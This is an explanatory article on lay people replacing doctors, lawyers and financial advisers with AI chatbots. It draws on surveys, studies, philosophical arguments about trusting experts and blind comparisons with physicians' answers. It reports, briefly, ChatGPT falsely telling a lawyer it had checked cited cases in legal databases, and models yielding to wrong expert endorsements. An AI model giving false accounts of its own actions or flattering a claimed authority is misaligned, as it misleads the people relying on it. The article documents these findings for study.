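# Replacing human experts with AI for advice on professional topics: benefits, and concerns for users

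## What a human adviser provides and how people now use AI instead

Replacing a human expert with AI means asking a chatbot a question that people ordinarily bring to a doctor, lawyer, financial adviser or other trained specialist, and acting on the reply without consulting one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text in reply to text. They answer questions on medicine, law, finance or engineering at any hour, often for free. Lay users, who have no training in the field, can find the answers hard to judge. About half of US adults now use AI chatbots, and roughly one in four use them daily, according to the US polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026).

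*AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), a report by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes one such exchange. Ayrin Santoso is a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision. The family put it down to tiredness. Santoso typed the symptoms and the advice the family had already received into ChatGPT, which warned of a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and a possible stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure at once, found that the reading fitted the warning, and went to hospital. She has since recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye.

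OpenAI chose that story, which ends well. But in July 2026 the company was facing a lawsuit in which a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT's recommendations delayed treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a life-threatening blood clot in the lungs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The Indonesian family could check the warning with a blood-pressure monitor, but people have no such test for most professional advice.

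### What a specialist supplies besides an answer

Before answering, a specialist asks questions that draw out facts the client did not think to mention, examines the client or reads the documents, and judges how general rules apply to the case. The specialist also follows up afterwards. Specialists owe a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care over their advice, and they usually hold a licence that a regulator can withdraw and insurance that pays if the advice causes a loss. Chatbots provide some of these things.

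AI chatbots are inconsistent in asking the questions a human adviser would ask. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 conversations in which members of the public asked an LLM about a medical scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out relevant facts. Users added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16, sometimes because the model asked and sometimes unprompted. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) all date from 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that newer GPT models are more likely to ask follow-up questions, and in July 2026 the company claimed further gains for GPT-5.5 Instant, the model on its free plan. Those claims rest on OpenAI's own evaluations.

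The quality of AI financial advice also depends on the user. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for spending and investing advice, gave the requests to GPT-5.2, and simulated the results of following its advice for life. They also tried a structured request that set out the person's finances in detail and asked for advice in that person's best interest. The resulting advice relied less on rules of thumb and kept spending steadier over a lifetime. A user who knows what to include therefore gets better advice, and a human adviser asks questions largely so that clients don't need to know this themselves.

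A chatbot cannot physically examine a user, but it can read the documents they upload. In a March poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 41% of US adults who had used AI for health in the past year had given it personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes. People with legal problems also share documents. In one of the conversations that users shared for *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, a study by the UK law reform charity JUSTICE, a person pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". However, the user still chooses which documents to share, and may not know which clause or test result matters.

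Chatbots offer judgement about individual cases, even where their makers disclaim it. OpenAI states that ChatGPT's health feature is not for diagnosis or treatment. Yet *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew survey report, found that a quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. The judgement can also vary for no good reason. Bean and colleagues found two users who had sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

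Chatbots are weaker than human advisers at following up. A clinic books the next appointment, and a lawyer tracks the filing date. A chatbot may store earlier conversations and compare this month's blood test with the last one, but it usually responds only when the user comes back, and a user who wrongly thinks the problem is over has no reason to return.

AI advice largely lacks the duty of care, licence and insurance that come with a human adviser. In *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, Morga (2026) reported for the Associated Press that certified financial planners in the US have a legal responsibility to give the most fitting advice, while AI tools have none. One planner interviewed for the article said, "There's no AI that is a fiduciary", meaning an adviser obliged to act in the client's interest. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates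 financial firms, does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, and people who lose money on a chatbot's tip cannot claim the compensation that covers regulated advice. In the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who held or were considering investments, 44% wrongly believed that the law regulates AI-generated financial information, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if it went wrong. Who is legally liable for a chatbot's bad advice is still disputed.

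Human specialists do not always provide everything on this list either. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research showing that financial advisers are often expensive, can give poor advice and sometimes have conflicts of interest. A fair comparison is between the chatbot and the specialist the user could actually have consulted, and some users could not have consulted one at all.

### Replacement, assistance and four things to measure

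In assistance, a specialist uses the AI or checks its output, as when a family doctor in rural Montana has an AI system draft visit notes, then reads and signs them. In replacement, a lay user acts on the AI's answer and no specialist sees it. Many cases fall between the two. Santoso's mother ended up with a doctor, but the decision to go to hospital depended on ChatGPT's reply. If the reply had been reassuring, no doctor would have been there to correct it. Using a chatbot to decide whether to see a professional is therefore a form of replacement at the point where the choice matters most, even for people who see their doctor regularly.

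Studies of such advice measure four different things, and a good result on one does not carry over to the next.

- **Perceived helpfulness** is how useful a reader judges an answer to be. In the Pew survey, 47% of those who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% called it somewhat helpful.
- **Accuracy** is whether the answer is correct. Users' ratings cannot settle that. Someone has to compare the answer with a standard, such as the agreed view of several doctors.
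- **The user's decision** is what the person does next. Bean and colleagues gave LLMs full written medical cases, and the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Members of the public who worked through the same cases with the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time.
- **The final outcome** is what happens to the patient, the legal claim or the savings. It depends on much besides the advice and takes longest to appear, so few studies reach it. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated it.

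### Advice that the buyer cannot judge

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. A client can read and sign a will, for example, without knowing whether it will hold up, and any fault may surface only after the client has died. Licences and duties of care exist partly to give buyers a reason to trust work they cannot check.

People who ask a chatbot for advice have to decide how much to trust each answer. Overtrust means relying on advice more than its accuracy warrants, as when a dismissed employee believes a chatbot's wrong deadline and files a claim too late. Undertrust means relying on it too little, as when a person with sudden chest pain ignores a chatbot's correct instruction to call an ambulance because it came from a machine. Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.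 For example, a saver might accept a chatbot's correct explanation of an index fund but reject its outdated figure for a tax allowance.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health and argue, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, that users cannot learn when to rely on a system whose reliability is inconsistent. Yet in a June poll by KFF (2026), 56% of US adults were confident that they could tell whether health information from AI chatbots was true or false, as were 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly. The poll did not test this ability. Frequent users may have learned to spot errors, or they may have trusted the tool to begin with.

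### How many people ask, and how many stop there

Health is the best-documented topic. Three independent US surveys produced similar figures, though their questions differed somewhat. In the Pew survey of June 2026, 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. KFF's March poll found that 32% had sought health information or advice from AI in the past year (29% about physical health and 16% about mental health). West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports the lowest figure, one in four, from the earliest of the three surveys, which the polling company Gallup conducted between October and December 2025. Monthly use of AI for health rose from 17% of adults in June 2024 to 29% in KFF's June 2026 poll.

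In OpenAI's own survey, three in five US adults said they had used AI for health in the previous three months, nearly double the share that the independent polls found over a longer period. The company's usage logs are more informative about volume. More than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness in January 2026, and more than 300 million by July. Seven in ten of the US conversations took place outside normal clinic hours.

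Far fewer people use AI in place of a doctor. In the Gallup survey, 84% of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days still saw a healthcare provider, while 14% said they had skipped a visit they would otherwise have made because of what the AI told them. The 14% figure is the most direct measure of replacement in any of the polls. West Health projects it to roughly 14 million adults, but 14% of the 66 million users it counts would be about 9 million, so the percentage is more reliable. KFF asked more broadly whether people followed up with a professional after consulting AI. Of those who had asked about physical health, 58% did; for mental health the figure was 42%. Some of the others had no need to, since questions about subjects such as vitamins seldom require an appointment. Young adults followed up less often. Of all Americans aged 18 to 29, 21% had asked AI about their physical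 health and then not followed up, which is more than half of the users in that age group.

Cost is one reason people use AI instead of a human adviser. In the Gallup survey, 32% of recent users earning under $24,000 a year said they turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

The JUSTICE study, which surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026, offers the clearest figures for law. Of the 1,428 who had faced a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Only around 14 of those 233 (6%) had used nothing else. Chatbot users consulted an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for non-users. But the other sources included friends, search engines and government websites, and only 33.9% of chatbot users had sought a solicitor's advice, compared with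 44.6% of non-users. The figures do not show whether people avoided solicitors because they had a chatbot or used a chatbot because they could not afford a solicitor.

Estimates of how many people use AI for financial guidance vary widely. Choukhmane and colleagues cite commercial surveys by Lloyds Banking Group and J.D. Power in which around half of US and UK adults reported doing so. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports a much lower figure from Gallup: 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year used AI tools, and 32% used a professional adviser. Only three-quarters of adults had sought any guidance, so about one adult in seven used AI for it. Gallup conducted the survey with Edward Jones, a firm that sells financial advice, but its figure is the better guide because it drew its sample at random from the population. People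 under financial stress used AI somewhat more than the financially secure (21% against 15%) and professional advisers far less (14% against 60%). The nearest evidence on relying on AI alone is about attitudes and comes from the FCA survey, in which 38% of the young investors thought it fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a random sample of a million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from March and April 2026. In about 6% of them, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 27% were about health and wellness and 11% about personal finance. Users' questions covered topics such as medication doses, immigration routes and credit card debt. Some users said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. The transcripts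 do not show who acted on the replies.

Companies have begun to build products for this demand. On 7 January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space within ChatGPT that can draw on a user's medical records and fitness apps, "supporting, not replacing" care from clinicians. More than 70% of early testers kept asking health questions in the ordinary chat window, so when OpenAI opened the feature to US users generally in July, it let people use their connected records in any conversation. Apple launched a research app in November whose answers link to peer-reviewed sources. According to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026), the study will examine whether users trust and understand the answers and find them helpful.

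### Which kind of study answers which question

Researchers have studied the subject in seven main ways. Each result applies to the model tested, and many of the most-cited studies used models from 2020 to 2024.

| Type of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison: raters judge answers without knowing who or what wrote them | Do readers or specialists rate AI answers as highly as human ones? | Whether anyone would act on the answer |
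| Labelling experiment: people see the same advice under different source labels | How far does the adviser's name alone change trust? | Whether the advice is right |
| Experiment with wrong advice: researchers plant errors | Do lay users notice, or follow the error? | How often chatbots make such errors |
| Decision experiment: people use AI to work through a vignette, a short written case | Do people choose better with AI than without it? | Whether they would choose the same way with their own health or money at stake |
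| Audit: researchers put test questions straight to the AI | How often is the advice correct and safe? | What a lay user would have asked, and done next |
| Records of real use: chat logs, court filings, clinic data | What do people ask, and what do they do? | What would have happened without the AI |
| Case report: an account of one person's experience | What kinds of harm or benefit can occur? | How common they are |

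## The arguments for and against replacing the expert

Supporters of replacement compare chatbots with the help people actually get, which is often none. Critics ask how a person without training could tell a good answer from a bad one. Both arguments rest largely on factual claims that researchers can test.

### The case for replacement

Many people with a professional problem never reach a specialist, because they cannot pay, the wait is too long or the nearest one is too far away. Pierga's *GPT, Esquire* (2026) reports that people without a lawyer brought half of the new cases in US federal appeals courts in 2025, and names expense as a main reason. The figure does not separate litigants who could not afford a lawyer from those who did not want one. The Gallup surveys also showed differences between richer and poorer users in medicine and finance. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots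 for Health Advice* (2026) describes a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that attributes patients' growing use of chatbots to poor access to care rather than a liking for the technology.

People who do reach a specialist may still get poor advice. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research on financial advisers' misconduct, fees and conflicts of interest. Money can also affect expert research. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a 1999 comparison of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the studies that nonprofit organisations sponsored, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies sponsored. Doctors rely on such reports, but these figures don't measure how often a doctor's advice to a patient is skewed. Specialists also disagree with one another, leaving the client to choose between them.

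AI is cheap, available at any hour and able to explain the same point repeatedly. People may also find it easier to tell a machine something shameful. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. They gave 965 participants a hypothetical problem, such as credit card debt, and varied its cause. Most people preferred a human adviser when the debt came from unavoidable medical bills, but the preference shifted to AI when it came from frivolous spending. A second experiment, with 744 people, found that participants also chose AI when the researchers described it as more competent than the human. In a third, people wrote about an embarrassing problem of their own, and 33% of those writing to a human tried to justify their behaviour, compared with 15% of those writing to AI. This may mean that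 people were more candid with AI, but it does not show that they gave it all the facts it needed.

Supporters conclude from these premises that imperfect AI advice may still be better than what the person would otherwise have. That conclusion also depends on a premise they often leave unstated, that acting on a wrong answer is not much worse than having no answer. For example, a confident wrong answer about eviction law may lead a tenant to move out, when with no answer they might have stayed put and asked around.

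### The case against replacement

Lay users cannot check an AI's conclusion, but patients cannot check a doctor's either, so critics have to show that the problem is worse with AI. Their main reason is that chatbots write well whether or not they are right. Jonah Perlin, a law professor whom Pierga interviewed, said that AI can make a court filing look convincing even when it is factually wrong. When a person commands a field's language, that is some evidence of knowledge, since people usually learn the two together. The philosopher P.D. Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that this does not hold for chatbots. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel that they know something without having judged it.

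Lay users also don't know which facts matter, and may leave out the one that would change the answer.

An AI's errors can also reach more people than one expert's. A doctor who misremembers a dose endangers their own patients, and a pharmacist who trained elsewhere may catch the mistake. An error that affected one in ten thousand of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users would reach about 30,000 people every week. Supporters can reply that a company can correct a model for every user at once, whereas a profession takes years to drop a bad habit. Magnus doubts that a visible correction proves much, because the company may have fixed only the answer that drew complaints.

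Nobody takes responsibility for an AI's answer as a professional does for their advice. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. A lawyer who uses AI takes on that responsibility, and the American Bar Association's guidance tells lawyers to review AI output carefully before relying on it. Pierga notes that the guidance does not cover people who represent themselves. This objection would be much weaker if a company accepted responsibility for what its chatbot told people.

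The last worry is that, in the long run, people who always ask a chatbot may lose the ability to judge for themselves. The philosopher Benjamin Lange calls this expertise atrophy in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025). The supply of specialists could also shrink. Junior lawyers and doctors learn on routine cases, and if those cases go to chatbots, fewer people will gain the experience that hard cases require, leaving fewer specialists to find the chatbots' errors.

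Observations could support or undermine each of the factual premises on both sides.

| Premise | What would support it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| AI users have no specialist to turn to | People who rely on AI alone mostly lack money, time or a specialist nearby | People with easy access to a specialist rely on AI alone just as often |
| Human advisers err often enough to matter | Specialists who judge the same case separately give conflicting or wrong advice | Specialists rarely err on the questions that lay users bring |
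| People tell AI what they hide from humans | Users with real problems disclose more of the relevant facts to AI | Users leave out the same facts whoever is asking |
| Imperfect AI advice beats the usual alternative | In a randomised trial, people with AI decide better than people with their usual sources | They decide no better, or make costlier mistakes |
| Lay users cannot detect errors | Users follow wrong advice as readily as right advice | Users reject wrong advice more often |
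| Fluent wording hides errors | Better wording raises trust in equally accurate answers | Trust follows accuracy whatever the wording |
| Errors repeat across users | Many users, or several models, get the same wrong answer to the same problem | Errors vary, so that asking again exposes them |
| Reliance weakens judgement | Long-term users become worse at deciding without AI than similar non-users | Their unaided decisions hold steady or improve |
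| Reliance shrinks the supply of experts | Trainee posts fall fastest in fields where AI takes over routine work | Chatbots send specialists more clients than they take away |

### Why it can be rational to trust what one cannot check

Philosophers studied laypeople's dependence on experts long before chatbots. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) considers a layman, B, who believes a claim because an expert, A, believes it. B has not gathered the evidence and lacks the competence to do so. B also cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig holds that B's belief can still be rational, provided that B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, since nobody can gather the evidence for more than a few of them.

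Hardwig argues that laypeople who insist on thinking independently about everything end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself. He applies this even to patients who receive conflicting medical opinions. In his view, they should not read up on the problem and then make a diagnosis alone.

Both sides can use Hardwig's argument. He says that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than the layperson's own, so supporters of replacement can argue that deferring to a chatbot is rational whenever it is better informed than the user. However, his experts earn deference through long and systematic inquiry, and he requires any sound chain of trust to end with someone who holds the evidence. A language model has not examined any patients. It draws on what other people wrote, and the user often cannot see who they were or what they knew.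 A link to a clinical guideline restores part of the chain if the guideline supports the answer.

### Five ways to choose an expert, applied to AI

Hardwig thought that laypeople could spot only the more obvious frauds. Goldman asks whether they can do better when two apparent experts disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence that might help them: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, signs of bias, and track records. The same problem arises when a chatbot contradicts a doctor or another chatbot. Many users never see such a disagreement because they consult only one source.

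A novice can seldom judge an expert's premises directly, but Goldman thinks a debate between experts can offer a clue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. He gives less weight to quick, smooth delivery, because a well-coached witness can fake it. In a chatbot, such delivery is almost no evidence of expertise, since chatbots are quick and smooth on every subject. They will also usually argue either side on request. Users can still check the parts of an argument that need no training, such as whether a cited court case exists, but they have to do it outside the chat. In the 2023 case that Magnus recounts, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the decisions it had cited were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting.

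**Agreement.** A second opinion adds evidence only if it is at least partly independent of the first. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which sets out how far new evidence should change a belief. Suppose that expert X endorses a claim H. The odds that H is true then rise by this factor:

P(X endorses H, given that H is true) ÷ P(X endorses H, given that H is false)

If expert Y then agrees, the odds rise by a further factor:

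P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is false)

Suppose X endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. X's endorsement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four, which raises a novice's confidence from 50% to 80%. If Y is equally good and judges independently, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by four again, and confidence reaches about 94%. But if Y only repeats X, the odds don't change and confidence stays at 80%, no matter how many others repeat X too.

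Agreement between chatbots may be weaker evidence than a second medical opinion. Magnus argues that consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one, though how far that is true depends on how much their errors overlap. A chatbot's agreement with a human expert can also mislead. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested how language models respond to answers endorsed by people with different levels of claimed expertise. The higher the claimed expertise, the more the models moved towards the endorsed answer, even when it was wrong. A wrong endorsement from a supposed expert also made them more confident in the error. Models that reason at length before answering were about as susceptible. So a patient who types in a doctor's diagnosis and asks whether it is right is not getting an independent opinion. Describing the symptoms without the diagnosis would be a better test.

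A medical licence shows that qualified people have checked a doctor's knowledge and methods. General-purpose chatbots have no such licence. Specialists do test them, but a high score is a limited credential because it covers only what was tested. For example, the models that Bean and colleagues tested did well on written cases, but members of the public who used them did not.

**Interests and biases.** Goldman regards an expert's interests as one of the easier things for a novice to find out. AI has some advantage here, since a chatbot earns no commission on a pension plan. Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest because they work without social or economic pressure. Their makers do face such pressure, though, and a company that profits when people keep using its product has a reason to let it flatter them. Choukhmane and colleagues raise that worry but found that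 GPT-5.2's advice mostly followed standard financial guidance. They also found that the model recommended a higher share of stocks for men than for women, a bias that no single user could have noticed. About a third of the gap remained when the requests were identical except for the stated gender, and the rest came from differences in what men and women wrote. Studies of human advisers have also found gender differences in advice.

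**Track record.** Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. A layperson cannot predict a solar eclipse but can see whether it happens on the predicted day, or whether a mechanic's repair gets the car running. Repeated successes show that the person has expertise. A chatbot user can similarly check whether its advice fixes a faulty spreadsheet, but cannot build up a track record for a credence good such as a will, because the user cannot judge its quality even after receiving it.

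Magnus doubts that a chatbot's good record on one question is much evidence that its next answer will be right. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT about a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and then about an obscure thesis related to it. The answer on the argument could be quite good while the answer on the thesis was wrong. Someone who knew the argument but not the thesis would have seen the good answer and then trusted the wrong one. That model is now old, but companies still replace and adjust their models often, so a chatbot's record may come from a version that people no longer use.

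AI advisers are easier to test than human ones. Researchers can give a chatbot a standard set of a thousand cases and publish its score, which nobody does with a family doctor. But to use the results, a lay user has to find them, know which model they apply to and trust the people who ran the test.

### Whether AI can be an authority

Philosophers disagree about whether people can owe AI the same deference they owe an expert. Lange accepts that some systems are "artificial epistemic authorities", meaning they are reliable and much better placed than the user to know the answer. Majszak and Sartori, in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), also hold that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert. By contrast, *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative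 AI on Information Seeking* (2026) likewise ties expertise to practice, moral judgement and recognition by other people.

Magnus argues that a chatbot lacks even authority, because it has a model of how people talk but no model of the world, and so produces sentences regardless of whether they are true. In his example, a program that learned chess from everything people have written about the game would sometimes make illegal moves, because it would mix the rules with other things people say about it. He considers the objection that a language model trained on the board game Othello did form an internal representation of the board, and replies that its training data contained only records of games. His argument gives a reason to expect errors, but it cannot establish how many a given model makes, which a user needs to know when deciding whether to follow its advice.

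Much of the dispute is about whether an authority must have beliefs and be sincere, or only be reliable. Lange argues that if AI systems already serve as authorities, then theories that require an authority to have beliefs are mistaken. The argument for full deference is that users should replace their own reasons with the AI's verdict, because mixing in a less reliable person's judgement lowers the average accuracy. Lange rejects full deference because users may wrongly assume the system has already taken their reasons into account, and because it shows none of the hesitation by which human experts reveal doubt.

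Under Lange's alternative, users defer to a reliable system unless the question lies outside the area where the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or repeated error, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something relevant that the system probably did not consider. This is sensible advice for a doctor using a diagnostic tool, but lay users will find it harder to follow because they may not know where a chatbot's competence ends or which of their own facts are relevant. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) sets a similar condition. People can rightly treat a calculator as an authority because they understand well enough what it can and cannot do. A general chatbot's limits are much harder to learn because it will attempt almost any question.

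### The verdict depends on the comparison

The same chatbot can be better than the alternative for one person and worse for another. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, 100 people each face a yes-or-no legal question, such as whether they still have time to bring a claim, and a chatbot would give 80 of them the right answer.

| What the person would otherwise use | Right answers out of 100 | Effect of using the chatbot instead |
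|---|---|---|
| A good specialist | 95 | 15 fewer right answers |
| An average specialist | 75 | 5 more |
| A web search | 65 | 15 more |
| Nothing, so the person guesses | 50 | 30 more |

Suppose that only 40 of the 100 can see the good specialist and the other 60 have to guess. They get 68 right answers, 38 from the specialist and 30 from guessing. If everyone used the chatbot, they would get 80. If the 40 kept the specialist and only the other 60 used the chatbot, they would get 86. Replacing the specialist therefore helps the group as a whole but harms the members who give up a good specialist for the chatbot.

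Whether the chatbot is better than guessing depends on how much harm each mistake does, as well as how often it is right. Suppose a wrong guess does one unit of harm, because people who know they are guessing act cautiously. Guessing then does the 100 people 50 units of harm. If people act boldly on the chatbot's 20 wrong answers and each mistake does three units of harm, the total is 60, so the chatbot leaves them worse off than guessing even though it is right far more often.

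The simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues shows the same effect with a real model. GPT-5.2's advice improved on what Americans now do with their money. Many people of all ages reported little financial wealth, while nearly everyone who followed the advice in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. But the advice fell short of what economic theory recommends. People who followed it cut their spending sharply after losing a job, even when they had enough savings to avoid doing so, and spent too little of their savings in retirement. The results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. The simulation did not include a human adviser, so it does not show whether someone who already has a good one should switch.

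AI advice is best compared with what the user would have done without it. For people who skip a doctor's visit because of what AI tells them, that is seeing the doctor, but for people who have no doctor to see, it may be searching the web, asking a relative or waiting to see what happens.

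## Blind comparisons: are AI answers as helpful as those of experts?

In a blind comparison, researchers take a question that someone has asked an expert, give it to an AI, and show both answers to raters without saying who wrote which. They usually shuffle the order and delete phrases that would identify the author, such as a chatbot's reminder that it is not a doctor. The raters then choose the better answer or score each one for qualities such as helpfulness and empathy. People may rate an answer higher or lower if they know a machine wrote it, so hiding the author ensures that any preference is based on the text.

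These ratings measure perceived helpfulness. They can also be evidence of accuracy, but only if the raters know enough to recognise a mistake and the researchers ask them to look for one.

### Chatbots against doctors

The best-known blind comparison, and one of the oldest, is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer the public's medical questions. Each question had a reply from a physician whose credentials the forum's moderators had checked. In December 2022, the researchers entered each question into ChatGPT, which had been released three weeks earlier and used GPT-3.5. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers and preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of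 the chatbot's answers good or very good, against 22.1% of the physicians'. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'.

ChatGPT's answers were also four times as long, averaging 211 words compared with the physicians' 52. One user had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. In three sentences, the physician said the user would probably be fine, and advised flushing the eye and possibly contacting a poison helpline. ChatGPT explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, and which symptoms called for a doctor. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer. Length explains some but not all of the raters' overall preference for ChatGPT. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the physicians' replies, the raters still preferred ChatGPT in 62% of evaluations.

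Tone mattered too. Another user had hit their head on a metal bar while running. The physician listed danger signs, such as vomiting and confusion, and told the user to rush to an emergency room if any appeared in the next 24 hours. The raters gave this reply a higher average score for quality than ChatGPT's (4.67 against 4.33 out of 5), but all three preferred ChatGPT's, which they rated far more empathetic (4.67 against 2.33).

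The study had two weaknesses that its authors acknowledge: the raters were also coauthors, and nobody checked the answers' accuracy separately. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* avoids the first weakness by repeating the comparison with a large sample of people recruited online. They too rated the chatbot's replies higher for empathy and quality, and trusted them more. The researchers also coded the wording of the replies and found that the chatbot's contained more validation, more praise for seeking help and more non-judgmental language, and seemed less hurried.

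Two reviews have since combined studies of this kind. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 comparisons of empathy from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, raters judged at least one chatbot significantly more empathetic than the health professionals. The reviewers could pool figures from 13 studies, all of which tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Because the rating scales differed, they used the standardised mean difference, the gap between two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings. This was 0.87 in the chatbots' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen chatbot answer would have about a 73% chance of getting a higher empathy rating than a randomly chosen human answer.

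The results behind that average varied widely. Nearly all the variation (97%) came from real differences between the studies rather than from chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one setting. The studies were also weak. Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias moderate in nine and serious in six. Fourteen of the 15 measured empathy with unvalidated methods, often a single question. The other study used an established ten-item questionnaire with people who had multiple sclerosis and found an effect of only 0.15.

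None of the raters in the 15 studies was the patient who had asked the question. Health professionals answered their own patients, with access to their records, in only two studies. GPT-4 beat the professionals by 0.48 in one, and dermatologists beat GPT-3.5 by 0.99 in the other. The chatbot's lead over the Reddit volunteers in the study by Ayers and colleagues was 1.91. Two studies are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that the chatbot's lead depends heavily on which human answers it is compared with.

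*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and pooled the empathy ratings from four of them. The pooled estimate was 1.02 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). At least three of the four studies were already in the review by Howcroft and colleagues, so this estimate is not independent of the earlier figure. None of the ten studies was a randomised trial, and the reviewers did not use a formal tool to rate the risk of bias.

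Richter and colleagues also describe exceptions to their average result. In a Chinese comparison of answers to questions about autism, raters found ChatGPT more empathetic than the physicians but thought the physicians' answers more useful. They preferred the physicians' answers 46.9% of the time, ChatGPT's 34.9%, and a Chinese chatbot's the rest of the time. In a study of inflammatory bowel disease, the specialists and GPT-3.5 received almost identical empathy scores on single questions (3.95 and 3.98 out of 5). When raters judged excerpts from longer exchanges between patients and doctors, they rated ChatGPT less empathetic and worse overall.

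Difficult questions can also reverse the result. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about drug treatment that health professionals, mostly physicians, had sent to a counselling service. The evaluators rated the physicians' answers markedly higher for quality and found factually wrong information three to eight times as often in ChatGPT's answers.

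Most of these results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*. In August 2025 they put 50 questions from r/AskDocs to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four doctors rated the answers on ten criteria, including accuracy, safety and completeness. More than 90% of the ratings were positive on nine criteria for Gemini and on seven for GPT-5. For the forum's most popular physician replies to the same questions, at least 45% of the ratings were negative on nine criteria.

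The gap is striking, but Cornelisse and colleagues were testing their rating scheme and warn against treating the forum replies as a benchmark for physicians. They hid from the raters which AI model wrote each answer, but do not state whether they also hid which answers came from humans. The newest models in any of these comparisons date from 2025, so it is unclear how 2026 models would do.

### Cancer patients and oncologists judge the same answers

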